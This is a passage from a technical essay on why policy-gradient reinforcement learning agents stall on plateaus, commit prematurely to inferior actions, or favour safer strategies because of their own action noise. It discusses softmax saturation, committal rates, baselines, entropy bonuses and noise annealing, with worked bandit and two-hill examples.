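Their alternative drops the $-\pi(a)$ and changes only the drawn action's logit, in proportion to $R-b$. The two updates have the same average if the baseline $b$ equals the average reward. When the policy is nearly deterministic, though, the usual update for the favoured action shrinks to almost nothing, while the alternative stays as large as $R-b$. Noise in the rewards therefore keeps moving the favoured action's logit, which can fall far enough for the agent to try another action. A baseline that is too high has a more systematic effect, because each draw of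 the favoured action then makes it less likely.

In one of Garg and colleagues' bandits, two arms give a reward of 0 and one gives 1, with noise of standard deviation 1. The agent starts with a logit of 10 on one of the zero-reward arms, so the best arm has a probability of about 0.00005. Over 1,000 draws, agents with the alternative update learned to choose well, while agents with the usual update or even the exact gradient learned nothing. When Garg and colleagues removed the reward noise, no method moved away from the bad arm. With a baseline that started too low, the alternative did worse than the usual update even from a uniform policy.

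They also tested it on two standard control tasks: MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, and Acrobot, where a two-link pendulum has to swing itself up. Halfway through training they swapped the left and right actions, so that a well-trained policy now put high probability on bad actions. On MountainCar, the usual update did not recover with the settings that had worked best before the swap, but the alternative did. Its advantage on Acrobot was smaller. The escort transform slightly outperformed the alternative update on MountainCar but did worse on Acrobot, and its results depended on the choice of $p$.

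These experiments show that an agent can recover from a saturated policy, but they do not include PPO. The recovery also depends on reward noise or an optimistic baseline. The three-arm example has fixed rewards, so it would have neither once the baseline had settled at 0.9.

### Exponential time with exact gradients

In a bandit, following the exact gradient from a uniform starting policy never lowers the best arm's probability, so the three-arm plateau might be blamed on its lopsided start. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) prove in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* that this guarantee does not extend to tasks with many states.

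Their task is a long chain of states in which the agent can stop or continue. Stopping gives a reward of about 0.5. Continuing gives no immediate reward but leads, through an intermediate state with a similar choice, to the next state in the chain. Most states also have a third action, which gives about 0.5 and nearly always ends the episode. At the far end, the right action gives a reward of nearly 1 and the wrong one gives nearly -1. The discount is mild enough that the best policy is to continue everywhere, but a single stop on the way loses the final reward.

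A uniform policy earns about zero at the far end because the rewards from right and wrong actions cancel out. In earlier states, continuing therefore looks worse than stopping, so the gradient makes continuing less likely. The gradient reverses only once the policy has learned to collect the reward in the later states. By then, the probability of continuing is very small, and recovery time is inversely proportional to that probability.

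The states cannot all recover at once, because each one depends on those further along. Let $t_s$ be the number of steps until state $s$, counted from the rewarding end, reaches a fixed value of about one half. Li and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor,

$$t_s\;\ge\;\sqrt{\eta}\,(1-\gamma)^2\,t_{s-2}^{\,1.5},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Each wait is thus roughly the 1.5th power of the wait two states earlier. Leaving out the other factors, a wait of a million steps becomes a billion, then about 30 trillion, then more than $10^{20}$. The first wait is already long, of order $|S|/\eta$ with $|S|$ states in total, because the construction splits the far end into many copies that the agent rarely visits.

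The number of such stages grows with the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, which gives a total of at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps before the average shortfall across states drops to 0.07. Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The result holds with exact gradients, a uniform initial policy, and episodes that start in every state equally often.

The last condition let the agent succeed in the ten-choice task, but it is not enough here. In the ten-choice task, a wrong answer earned no reward, so the gradient never pushed the agent away from the right one. In the chain, the agent can get a decent reward by stopping at any point, and it learns to stop before the later states improve. A long route that offers a decent reward for stopping at each step is therefore much harder to learn than one that offers it only at the start.

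Li and colleagues built this example as a worst case, and they do not give values for the constants. The theorem also requires the number of states to be at least a constant times $(1-\gamma)^{-6}$, with $\gamma$ above 0.96, so $(1-\gamma)^{-6}$ alone is over 240 million. The result rules out any general guarantee that softmax policy gradient is fast, but it provides little evidence about how often real tasks behave this way.

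### Committing to the wrong arm

Natural policy gradient removes much of the slowness when gradients are exact. For a softmax policy with a single decision, it adds $\eta\,r(a)$ to each logit, without the factor $\pi(a)$. In the three-arm example with a step size of 1, the best arm catches up with the safe one in 69 steps.

When the agent has only samples, the same speed can make it commit too early. The update divides each reward by the drawn arm's probability. Without a baseline, it raises the safe arm's logit by about 0.9 every time that arm is drawn. By hand calculation, the agent has a 0.17% chance of ending up on the best arm.

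*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* introduces the committal rate to measure this danger. Imagine that the agent draws the same action $a$ at every step, and let $\pi_t(a)$ be that action's probability after $t$ updates. The committal rate is

$$\kappa(a)=\sup\big\{\alpha\ge0:\;t^{\alpha}\,(1-\pi_t(a))\ \text{stays bounded}\big\}.$$

A rate of 1 means that the probability of doing anything else shrinks like $1/t$. If it shrinks exponentially, the rate is infinite.

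The chance of drawing $a$ forever is the product of all the $\pi_t(a)$. This chance is zero for plain softmax policy gradient, which has a committal rate of 1, and positive for natural policy gradient without a baseline, which has an infinite committal rate. An algorithm can be certain to reach the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every inferior action. This condition is not sufficient, because an algorithm that never changes its policy also meets it, with a committal rate of zero.

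Plain softmax is safer, but it still reacts slowly. In the same example, REINFORCE with a step size of 1 and no baseline has about a 12% chance of drawing only the safe arm in its first 1,000 draws.

The committal rate implies a trade-off between speed and certainty. For a broad class of algorithms with no outside information about which action is best, convergence to the best action with probability 1 cannot be faster than order $1/t$. An algorithm that can settle on an action faster than this has some chance of never reaching the best one. The theorem assumes noiseless rewards, so this risk arises only because the agent's policy determines which rewards it sees.

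*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* uses this theorem to explain why results in practice vary so much with the random seed. PPO builds on natural policy gradient, so the same property that makes it fast would also make some runs fail. This explanation is plausible, but the theorem does not cover PPO's clipping.

If failed runs are unavoidable, one remedy is to train an ensemble of independent agents with the same update and keep the best. With natural policy gradient, a number of runs proportional to $\log(1/\delta)$ is provably enough for at least one to reach the best action at an exponential rate with probability $1-\delta$. The constant of proportionality depends on how often a single run succeeds. In the three-arm example, a 95% chance of at least one success would take about 1,760 runs. This is practical for a bandit, where each run settles quickly, but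 it would not be for a large network. An ensemble works best when individual runs succeed fairly often, which a narrow optimum makes unlikely.

### Equal variance, different outcomes

Whether the agent commits too early also depends on the baseline. The usual theory of noisy gradients explains learning speed by the shape of the objective and the variance of the gradient estimates. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) tested whether variance is enough. It took the baseline that minimizes the variance of the estimates, then added a fixed amount to get one new baseline and subtracted the same amount to get another. Both give estimates with the same variance.

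One experiment compared a higher and a lower baseline on a bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, using sampled natural policy gradient from a start that favoured the worst arm. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best arm. With the lower one, some runs ended up on the arm with reward 0.7, as did some with the minimum-variance baseline. The sign of $R-b$, the reward minus the baseline, explains the difference. A low baseline usually makes it positive, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it just did, while a high baseline often makes it negative, which moves the agent away from its recent choices.

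Chung and colleagues prove that the minimum-variance baseline can lead to permanent failure on this kind of bandit, while any baseline between the best and second-best rewards leads to the best arm with probability 1, despite its higher variance. Such a baseline raises the best arm's probability whichever arm the agent draws. It is of little practical use because choosing it requires knowing the two highest rewards.

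With a bad baseline, larger steps make a run more likely to settle on the wrong arm. In a test with two arms, rewards of 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1, 5% of runs settled on the wrong arm at the smallest of three step sizes, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

A similar pattern appeared in an experiment with a grid of four rooms. The agent starts in one corner. Two neighbouring rooms hold goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the furthest room holds a goal worth 1. With the lowest baseline, the agent learned a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. With higher baselines, it earned more reward and its policy stayed more random, but it did not fully converge to the best route. The experiment used exact action values, so errors in estimating those values can't explain the failures.

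To fix this, Chung and colleagues propose choosing actions with a separate behaviour policy that keeps trying every action, then reweighting the rewards to correct for the difference between that policy and the one being learned. They prove that in bandits this leads natural policy gradient to the best arm for any bounded baseline, provided that the smallest probability in the behaviour policy shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt t$. The agent keeps collecting data about every action, but to do so it must go on choosing actions that it estimates to be bad, and on a long narrow route every such choice can ruin an episode.

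### The step-size cliff

Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes*, looked for premature commitment in ordinary training runs. Their agent moves in a two-dimensional world where it receives a reward of 1 for reaching a nearby goal or 10 for reaching a distant one, and loses 0.01 for each step. They ran REINFORCE with 800 random step sizes between $10^{-8}$ and $10^4$, for up to 100,000 episodes each.

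With step sizes below the best one, the agent was slower but usually found a near-optimal policy, whereas just above it, training time rose sharply and many runs failed. The best step size was at the edge of the region where failures began, or slightly inside it, so setting it modestly too high could make training much slower or cause it to fail.

The runs suggest that large steps cause the agent to stop exploring, rather than simply throwing the policy off course. Jordan and colleagues tracked the policy's entropy and found that it fell faster with larger steps. Both successful and failed runs had temporary drops in return, but the failed ones then stayed on a plateau with low entropy. A few of the failed runs recovered late in training.

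PPO showed the same sharp drop in this world. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, PPO's action noise also shrank as the step size rose past the best value. But at the highest step sizes, the noise grew again while the return fell, probably because of ordinary divergence. Many runs with neural networks also failed at small step sizes, especially with continuous actions, and Jordan and colleagues don't explain why.

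Allowing only updates that improve the average return does not prevent overcommitment, because switching entirely to any above-average action counts as an improvement. In the three-arm example, an agent that switched to always choosing the safe arm would raise its average reward from 0.883 to 0.9 but never find the best arm.

### What the first view replies

Supporters of the convergence view can answer much of this by using a different policy-gradient method. The exponential lower bound applies to the plain softmax gradient. With exact gradients, natural policy gradient takes on the order of $1/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon)$ steps to come within $\epsilon$ of the best return, regardless of the number of states. Li and colleagues themselves draw this contrast.

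A suitable baseline can also prevent the agent from locking onto a wrong arm. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* proves that sampled natural policy gradient converges to the best arm with probability 1 if the baseline is the policy's current average reward. With this baseline, the first draw of the worthless arm in the three-arm example lowers its logit by about 46, which nearly eliminates it. The safe arm's reward is then slightly below the policy's average, and a single draw of the best arm raises the best arm's logit by 100 or more. By a rough estimate, the agent usually settles on the best arm within a few thousand draws, while the exact softmax gradient would need 290,000 steps.

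This is a strong reply, but the theorem assumes the agent knows its exact average reward. When rewards are noisy, the step size in the proof also depends on the true mean reward of the arm the agent just drew, which a real agent would have to estimate. The expected gap shrinks like $1/t$, and the constant again depends on how low the best arm's probability falls. In tasks with many states, the analysis again assumes every state has some chance of being the starting state.

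A smaller step avoids many of the failures at the step-size cliff but requires more training. Whether that is acceptable depends on how easy the data are to collect.

The bandit and two-goal experiments show that an agent can stop trying a good action before it has learned the action's value. They don't test the effect of narrowness, because a bandit arm has no neighbours that the agent could pick through a small error, and the distant goal is a circle that the agent can enter from many directions. Giving up early is especially likely when the optimum is narrow, because random behaviour seldom hits it, but it can also happen when the optimum is wide and far from the agent's starting behaviour.

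## The case that a policy's own randomness favours safer strategies

Stalling and premature commitment both leave the agent with less reward than it could have earned. An agent may also avoid the narrow optimum for a better reason, which is that the safe strategy earns more while the agent's actions are noisy. The average return $J$ includes the reward lost to every mistake the policy makes, so the policy gradient points towards whatever does best with those mistakes included.

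### Walking along a cliff

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (second edition, 2018) illustrates this with an example called cliff walking. An agent must cross a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between the two corners are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, but stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps, while a route along the top row takes 17.

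The agent makes a random move 10% of the time and otherwise makes the move with the highest estimated value. The example compares two ways of estimating those values. After a move that earns $r$ and leads to state $s'$, Q-learning and SARSA adjust the old estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)\qquad\text{and}\qquad r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

respectively, where $a'$ is the move the agent actually makes next, random or not. Q-learning thus assumes perfect play from $s'$ onwards, while SARSA counts the agent's own slips. Q-learning learns the route along the edge and keeps falling off it. SARSA learns a longer, safer route and earns more during training.

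The agent moves at random 10% of the time, and a quarter of those moves go in any given direction, so it has a 2.5% chance of slipping off the cliff at the start and on each of the ten squares along the edge. Leaving other slips aside, it falls on about 24% of its attempts to walk along the edge. By taking the top row, the agent loses 4 more points in steps but avoids an average loss of over 20 points from falls. If it moved at random well under 1% of the time, the edge would be the better route for it too.

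Neither algorithm is a policy-gradient method, since both estimate action values and derive the policy from them. But the policy gradient theorem weights each action by $Q(s,a)$, the same quantity SARSA estimates, which includes the penalties the current policy will incur from later random actions. A policy-gradient agent near the cliff therefore has the same incentive as SARSA to keep away from it.

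The comparison is limited because the rate of random moves in the example is fixed, while a softmax agent can reduce its own. As it does, the edge becomes more attractive. Sutton and Barto note that both algorithms would end up on the edge if the random moves gradually faded out. But by then a policy-gradient agent might be trying the edge too rarely to learn that it has become the better route.

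A policy's randomness also favours safer choices when actions are continuous. Suppose an action $a$ earns a reward of $a$ if $a \le 1$ and −10 if $a > 1$. The best action is exactly 1, but the best mean for a Gaussian policy is about 0.28 below 1 when its standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.1, and about 0.035 below 1 when $\sigma=0.01$.

Noise affects the choice of strategy when the reward drops more steeply on one side of the peak than on the other, or when a strategy that needs less precision is available elsewhere. If the reward for action $a$ is $-a^2$, however, noise doesn't change the best strategy. A Gaussian policy with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ earns $-\mu^2-\sigma^2$ on average, so the noise lowers the average reward by $\sigma^2$ wherever the mean is, and the best mean is still 0.

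### Two hills

The second case is easiest to see with two well-separated hills of reward. In this hypothetical task, the agent chooses one number. A wide hill of height 1 and width 1 is centred at 0, and a narrow hill of height 2 and width 0.1 is centred at 5. Each hill has the shape

$$r(a)=h\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(a-c)^2}{2w^2}\Big)$$

with height $h$, width $w$ and centre $c$. The best action is 5, which earns 2.

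A Gaussian policy does not climb this reward function directly. It climbs the smoothed objective, which is the reward averaged over the policy's own noise. For one hill, the average is

$$J_\sigma(\mu)=\frac{h\,w}{\sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}}\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\mu-c)^2}{2(w^2+\sigma^2)}\Big).$$

Smoothing spreads a hill out but keeps its area the same. The narrow hill is twice as high as the wide one but has only a fifth of its area, so with heavy noise it ends up about a fifth as high. The two peaks are equal when

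$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.01+\sigma^2}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}},$$

which gives $\sigma\approx0.18$. Below that, the narrow hill is the better place for a noisy agent, and above it the wide hill is.

| Action noise $\sigma$ | Peak of the wide hill | Peak of the narrow hill | Starting means that lead up the narrow hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | above 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 1.41 | above 4.3 |
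| 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.97 | above 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.39 | above 3.4 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.20 | above 3.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.55 | no separate peak | none |

The last column shows that moderate noise can help the agent find a narrow optimum. It lowers the narrow hill, but it also lets the agent detect the hill from further away. Suppose the mean starts at 3.6. With $\sigma=0.5$, gradient ascent leads up the narrow hill, even though the agent would get more than twice as much reward on the wide one. If $\sigma$ then falls to zero, the agent ends up with the full reward of 2. With $\sigma=0.1$ from the start, it would have gone to the wide hill. At $\sigma=1.5$, every starting point leads to the wide hill.

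Suppose the agent has settled on the wide hill with $\sigma=1$, and the designer then reduces the noise. Once $\sigma$ drops below 0.18, the narrow hill is the highest point of the smoothed objective, yet the agent stays where it is because its gradient depends on the rewards around its mean, and the narrow hill is five units away. The agent draws an action within 0.2 of the narrow hill's centre about once in 1.4 million tries at $\sigma=1$, and less than once in $10^{21}$ tries at $\sigma=0.5$.

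Exact gradients would not help either. At $\sigma=1$, the narrow hill moves the mean towards it by about 0.00001 before the slope of the wide hill balances its pull. At $\sigma=0.5$, the pull is only about $10^{-20}$. Reducing the noise therefore raises the narrow peak but also weakens its pull on the mean.

Turning the noise off raises the agent's reward from 0.71 to 1, because the agent no longer misses the top of the wide hill. But it still aims for that hill, which it chose because of the mistakes the noise caused.

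### Smoothing as the spread of heat

*Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* gives a general account of this averaging. Fix one state and treat the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action as a temperature at the point $a$. Let the heat spread for a time $\sigma^2$. The temperature at a point $\mu$ is then exactly the average value $L$ of a Gaussian policy with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and it follows the heat equation

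$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial(\sigma^2)}=\tfrac12\,\Delta L,$$

where $\Delta L$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $L$ with respect to $\mu$. At a peak these derivatives are negative, so more noise lowers the average value. At the bottom of a valley they are positive, and more noise raises it. An agent that learns its own $\sigma$ by gradient ascent therefore becomes more random in valleys and less random on peaks.

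The strong maximum principle, a standard result about the heat equation, then implies that no noisy policy is a strict local maximum when the mean and the variance can both change, so an agent that converges to a strict local maximum must end up with a deterministic policy. This holds for one state at a time with the action values fixed. Across many states the improvements can cancel, so the result does not guarantee a good final policy. For instance, an agent on the wider of the two hills improves steadily by reducing $\sigma$ and ends with a deterministic policy there.

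Smoothing helps mainly by supplying a gradient where the original objective may have none. In a chaotic system, small differences grow like $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ measures how fast neighbouring trajectories separate. If $\lambda$ is larger than $-\log\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, this growth is faster than the discounting of later rewards. The return of a deterministic policy may then be too jagged to have a slope anywhere. A change of size $x$ in the parameters is only guaranteed to alter the return by at most a constant times $x^{-\log\gamma/\lambda}$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the exponent is about 0.1, so halving the change lowers this limit by only 7%. A Gaussian policy averages over the jagged parts, and the average always has a gradient.

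The averaging flattens fine detail much more than broad features. If the value of an action contains a ripple $\cos(ka)$, noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the ripple by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$. With $\sigma=1$, a ripple that repeats every 10 units keeps 82% of its height, while one that repeats every half unit shrinks by a factor of about $10^{34}$. A narrow optimum consists largely of such fine detail, so the averaging flattens it along with roughness that the agent would do better to ignore.

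Recovering the original objective from the smoothed one would mean running the heat equation backwards. That problem is ill-posed, because an arbitrarily small change in the smoothed function can lead to a very different original, or to none. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* concludes that policy gradients become inherently unstable as the policy's variance approaches zero.

That claim seems stronger than the mathematics supports. An agent that reduces its noise can collect new data at the lower noise level, so it does not have to reconstruct the sharper objective from what it learned earlier. The backward heat equation explains why data from a very noisy policy may contain almost no information about where the narrow optimum is, but it is less clear that it rules out finding the optimum in stages.

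Changing the shape of the noise would not remove the trade-off. Noise that spreads less keeps the smoothed objective closer to the original but leaves more of its roughness. The uncertainty principle, a theorem about functions and their frequencies, sets a lower limit on the product of how far the noise spreads and how much fine detail it preserves, and Gaussian noise already attains this limit.

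### An optimal amount of noise

*Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* infers that chaotic tasks have an optimal noise level. With too little noise the objective stays jagged, and with too much the updates become erratic and the optimum may disappear. The argument is informal, and the evidence comes mainly from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that had to learn to stand still. Its controller, a small neural network, was trained for 100 rounds with five random seeds at each of four noise levels.

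Training was stable at $\sigma=0.05$ and $\sigma=0.5$ but not at 0.005 or 5. The return of the noise-free controller was jagged around the initial policy but smooth around the policy that training reached with $\sigma=0.05$. The noise had moved the robot from the chaotic region to one where small changes to the controller had small effects. In a second experiment, training began with a controller that was close to a stable one but failed, and within 50 rounds the trained controller could balance a double pendulum upright.

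The experiment that came closest to testing a narrow optimum used a simulated drone with two propellers, moving in a vertical plane. To hover, the drone needs equal thrust from both propellers, and a small imbalance makes it flip. Training started from the optimal controller, computed with a standard method from control theory. With action noise of 0.1, the return dropped after one round of training and never recovered. The paper's explanation is that the optimum is a narrow peak, which the noise averaged away.

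This result has other possible explanations. Training rescaled every gradient to a fixed length, so the controller had to take a full step even where the true gradient was zero. On a sharp enough spike, that step alone could cause the drop. The experiment also used only one noise level, so it does not show whether less noise would have kept the drone at the optimum. And if the drone's motion near hovering is roughly linear and the cost roughly quadratic, noise should lower the return without moving the best controller much, as in the $-a^2$ example.

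### Smoothing as a way out of local optima

The same averaging can also help the agent. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* describes a 5×5 grid with a good reward in one corner and a worse one in another. The agent starts in a third corner and follows the exact gradient. About 25% of random initial policies led to the worse reward, but none did with an entropy bonus that faded during training.

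The bonus must have helped by changing the objective, because the gradients were exact and better data could not have improved them. Without the bonus, the two solutions lay in flat regions of parameter space, separated by a valley of poor policies. With the bonus and some random moves mixed into the policy, the straight line between the solutions became a smooth path that in some cases rose all the way. Some of the failed runs may have been on long plateaus rather than at true local maxima. The convergence theorems cannot be used to tell which, because every episode began in the same corner.

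In further experiments, simulated robots learned to move using Gaussian policies at several fixed noise levels, and were then tested without noise. On Hopper and Walker2d, a two-legged robot, policies trained with more noise than $\sigma=0.1$ received 2 to 8 times the reward of those trained at 0.1. Training with more noise also allowed larger learning rates, and the best rate at $\sigma=1$ was ten times the best rate at 0.1. On HalfCheetah, another running robot, the noise made little difference to the final reward.

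One poor Hopper policy looked like a local maximum when the noise was off, with the return curving downwards in about 84% of random directions. With the noise at $\sigma=1$, nearly all of this curvature was too small to measure, and the return rose steadily along a straight line to a better policy. The experimenters could draw this line because they already knew the better policy, but an agent would have had to find it.

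These results are good evidence that noise can remove obstacles, but they provide little evidence about narrow optima. The better Hopper policies came from training at high noise, so they must have earned a good return while making large errors. Smoothing favoured the more tolerant strategy, which here was also the better one.

### Optimisation by continuation

In numerical analysis, a method called continuation finds the maximum of a heavily smoothed version of a problem, then reduces the smoothing in steps and follows the maximum as it moves. An entropy bonus that fades during training does something similar. *Policy Gradient Algorithms Implicitly Optimize by Continuation* (Bolland, Louppe and Ernst, 2023) argues that maximising return plus an entropy bonus is equivalent to maximising the return of another policy with a larger variance. On this view, an agent with an entropy bonus is optimising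 a smoother objective than its own return.

Continuation succeeds if the maximum of the smoothed problem leads to the best solution of the original one. For exploration bonuses, Bolland and colleagues propose two criteria for the objective, which is the return plus the bonus. The objective is coherent to within $\epsilon$ if the policy that maximises it earns a return at most $\epsilon$ below that of the best policy. It is pseudoconcave if its only stationary point is its maximum, so gradient ascent cannot stop anywhere else.

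Keeping the best policy optimal conflicts with removing local maxima. By a 1999 theorem, a bonus can keep the best policy exactly optimal in every possible task only if it leaves the objective equal to the return, so such a bonus cannot remove a local maximum. A bonus that does remove one must either suit the particular task or cause some loss. The car in the valley, from the first section, is an example.

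Two further criteria concern the estimated gradients. A bonus is efficient to degree $\delta$ if, almost everywhere, an update improves the objective with probability at least $\delta$. It is attractive to degree $\delta$ if an update improves the actual return with at least that probability throughout a region that surrounds the objective's maximum and includes the policy that would earn the largest bonus. If a bonus is attractive, an agent that pursues it first has a good chance of later reaching the reward.

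Bolland and colleagues separate the two effects using a corridor of 15 squares with a reward only at the far end. The policy has a single parameter, the probability of moving right. The return has no misleading maximum, and neither bonus they tried changes which policy is best. But a policy that mostly moves left rarely reaches the reward in the eight episodes used for each update, and when no episode reaches it, the estimated gradient is exactly zero. Both bonuses made an update in the right direction more likely, so a bonus can help even when the objective needs no smoothing.

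### What a fixed entropy bonus costs

A bonus that never fades leaves the agent with a permanent error rate. Suppose one action is better than another by $\Delta$, and the agent picks the better one with probability $p$. With a bonus of weight $\tau$, it maximises

$$p\,\Delta-\tau\,\big[p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)\big].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta=\tau\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the error rate is

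$$1-p=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta/\tau}}.$$

The agent picks the worse action 1% of the time when the gap $\Delta$ is about $4.6\,\tau$, and 27% of the time when the gap equals $\tau$.

The effect is larger for a long sequence. In a deterministic task without discounting, the policy that maximises reward plus bonus gives each complete sequence of actions a probability proportional to $e^{R/\tau}$, where $R$ is its reward. The ten-choice task from the first section has one sequence with a reward of 1, a safe option with a reward of 0.5, and 1,023 sequences with no reward. The table shows the policy an agent would reach if it optimised the combined objective perfectly.

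| Bonus weight $\tau$ | Takes the safe option | Gets all ten right | Enters the route and fails | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | under 0.01% | over 99.9% | under 0.01% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 95% | 4% | 0.95 |
| 0.15 | 1.5% | 43% | 56% | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 1% | 13% | 86% | 0.13 |

With a weight above about 0.14, the agent still enters the route and makes mistakes there, earning less than it would by always taking the safe option. It does this because the route offers ten chances to collect a bonus for acting at random, while the safe option offers none after the first choice.

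An entropy bonus is an important exception to the idea that randomness favours safety. Noise that the agent cannot avoid makes the safe option more attractive, because errors on the narrow route lose reward, but an entropy bonus also rewards the agent for making those errors. For the correct sequence to outweigh all the wrong ones combined on a route with $n$ binary choices, the bonus's coefficient $\tau$ must be below about $1/(n\log2)$. This limit is about 0.14 for ten choices and below 0.05 for thirty.

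### Switching the noise off after training

In robotics, engineers often train a noisy policy and then deploy only its mean. In *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024) worked out how much this can lower the return. They assume the return changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the actions. With $d$ action dimensions and noise $\sigma$ in each, adding the noise changes any policy's return by at most $c=L\sqrt d\,\sigma$.

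Let $J_D$ be the return without noise and $J_\sigma$ the return with it, and let $\theta_D$ and $\theta_\sigma$ be the parameters that maximise each. Then

$$J_D(\theta_D)\le J_\sigma(\theta_D)+c\le J_\sigma(\theta_\sigma)+c\le J_D(\theta_\sigma)+2c.$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the noise's effect, and the middle step holds because $\theta_\sigma$ is the best choice for a noisy agent. The deployed policy therefore earns at most $2L\sqrt d\,\sigma$ less than the best deterministic one. There is also a task where the loss is at least $0.28\,L\sqrt d\,\sigma$, so no general bound can be much tighter.

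In the two-hill example, $L$ is about 12, which is the steepest slope of the narrow hill. Choosing the wide hill loses 1, and the bound rules this out only when $\sigma$ is below about 0.04. The true threshold is 0.18, so the bound requires a $\sigma$ about four times smaller than necessary. For a cliff where the reward drops in a single jump, $L$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

A very small $\sigma$ would keep the loss small, but it slows learning. The Gaussian update divides by $\sigma^2$, and the variance bound for the estimated gradient grows like $1/\sigma^2$. Montenegro and colleagues show that with fixed noise, the number of episodes that guarantees coming within $\epsilon$ of the best noisy policy grows like $1/\epsilon^3$, apart from logarithmic factors and a small error that depends on the task. To come that close to the best deterministic policy, they choose $\sigma$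 in proportion to $\epsilon$, and the number then grows like $1/\epsilon^7$, or $1/\epsilon^5$ if the task is smooth enough. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore multiplies the number by 128, or by 32 for the smoother tasks.

They trained policies on Hopper, HalfCheetah and a simulated swimmer with noise variances from 0.01 to 100. As expected, the gap between the noisy and the noise-free return grew with the noise. But the policies that performed best without noise came from training at intermediate variances, even though training with the least noise optimised the objective closest to the noise-free return. When the noise was in the actions, the best variance was 1 for the swimmer and 10 for the other two.

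The convergence theorems rely on a weaker form of gradient domination,

$$J^*-J(\theta)\le\alpha\,\lVert\nabla J(\theta)\rVert+\beta,$$

with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Any point where the gradient is zero must then be within $\beta$ of the optimum. On the two hills, the noise-free gradient is zero at the top of the wide hill, where the agent earns 1 less than it could, so $\beta$ has to be at least 1. The theorem then permits the agent to end up on either hill. It describes the cost of noise well when the local optima are all about equally good, but it does not settle whether an agent leaves a safe strategy for a much better narrow one.

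### Reducing the noise during training

Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods with Dynamic Stochasticity*, study what happens when the noise falls during training. Their method, a phased exploration schedule, runs an ordinary policy gradient method with fixed noise, lowers the noise, and continues from the policy it has reached. The noise in phase $p$ is

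$$\sigma_p=\sigma_{\max}\,(p+1)^{-y},\qquad p=0,1,2,\dots,$$

where the designer chooses the initial level $\sigma_{\max}$ and the exponent $y$. Under gradient domination, the final policy converges to the best deterministic one, and the number of episodes grows like $1/\epsilon^5$. That is the same order as for a fixed, very small $\sigma$ in a smooth task, so the proven rate is no better. The practical gain is that the agent does not have to start with almost no exploration.

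Many deep reinforcement learning systems instead learn $\sigma$ by gradient ascent along with the other parameters. Montenegro and colleagues prove a faster rate of $1/\epsilon^3$ for this approach, but only for convergence to the best noisy policy, and under stronger assumptions.

Both results again assume gradient domination, so neither shows that reducing the noise moves an agent from one hill to another. Montenegro and colleagues (2024) left open whether enough noise could remove all local optima. In the two-hill example, removing them does not suffice. At $\sigma=1.5$ the smoothed objective has a single maximum, but following that maximum as the noise falls leads to the top of the wide hill.

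The result changes if the ground around the narrow hill also rises. Suppose the narrow hill stands on a broad foothill of height 1.2 and width 1, also centred at 5. At $\sigma=2.5$, the smoothed objective has one maximum, at about 4.0. An agent climbs to it from any starting point. As the noise falls, the maximum moves towards 5, and the agent ends up on top of the narrow hill with a reward of 3.2. Early on, the noise smooths out the narrow peak, but the foothill brings the agent close enough to find it later.

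Gradually reducing the noise, or annealing, therefore works when strategies near the narrow optimum are also good on average. A racing driver's perfect line through a corner might be like this, because nearly perfect lines are also fast. Annealing fails when near misses earn nothing, as with a combination lock in the extreme case, and reward rises gradually toward a safe strategy from a wide range of other strategies.

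Without a foothill, annealing can still work if the agent starts close enough to the narrow hill, but the timing matters. The agent that started at 3.6 with $\sigma=0.5$ was climbing the narrow hill. If the designer cuts the noise to 0.1 before the agent's mean passes 4.3, the slope reverses and the agent goes back to the wide hill.

Nothing stops an agent that learns its own $\sigma$ from reducing its noise too early. At the top of either hill the gradient reduces the noise, so an agent on the wide hill becomes less and less likely to sample the narrow one.

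## Whether sparse and delayed rewards hide the payoff

In the two-hill example, the agent gets its reward right after each action. In many other tasks, it gets a reward only after a long series of actions, which causes two separate problems. A sparse reward is zero except at a few rarely reached outcomes, so the agent may never receive the payoff. Even an agent that often receives a delayed reward may credit the wrong actions, because the reward arrives long after the action that earned it.

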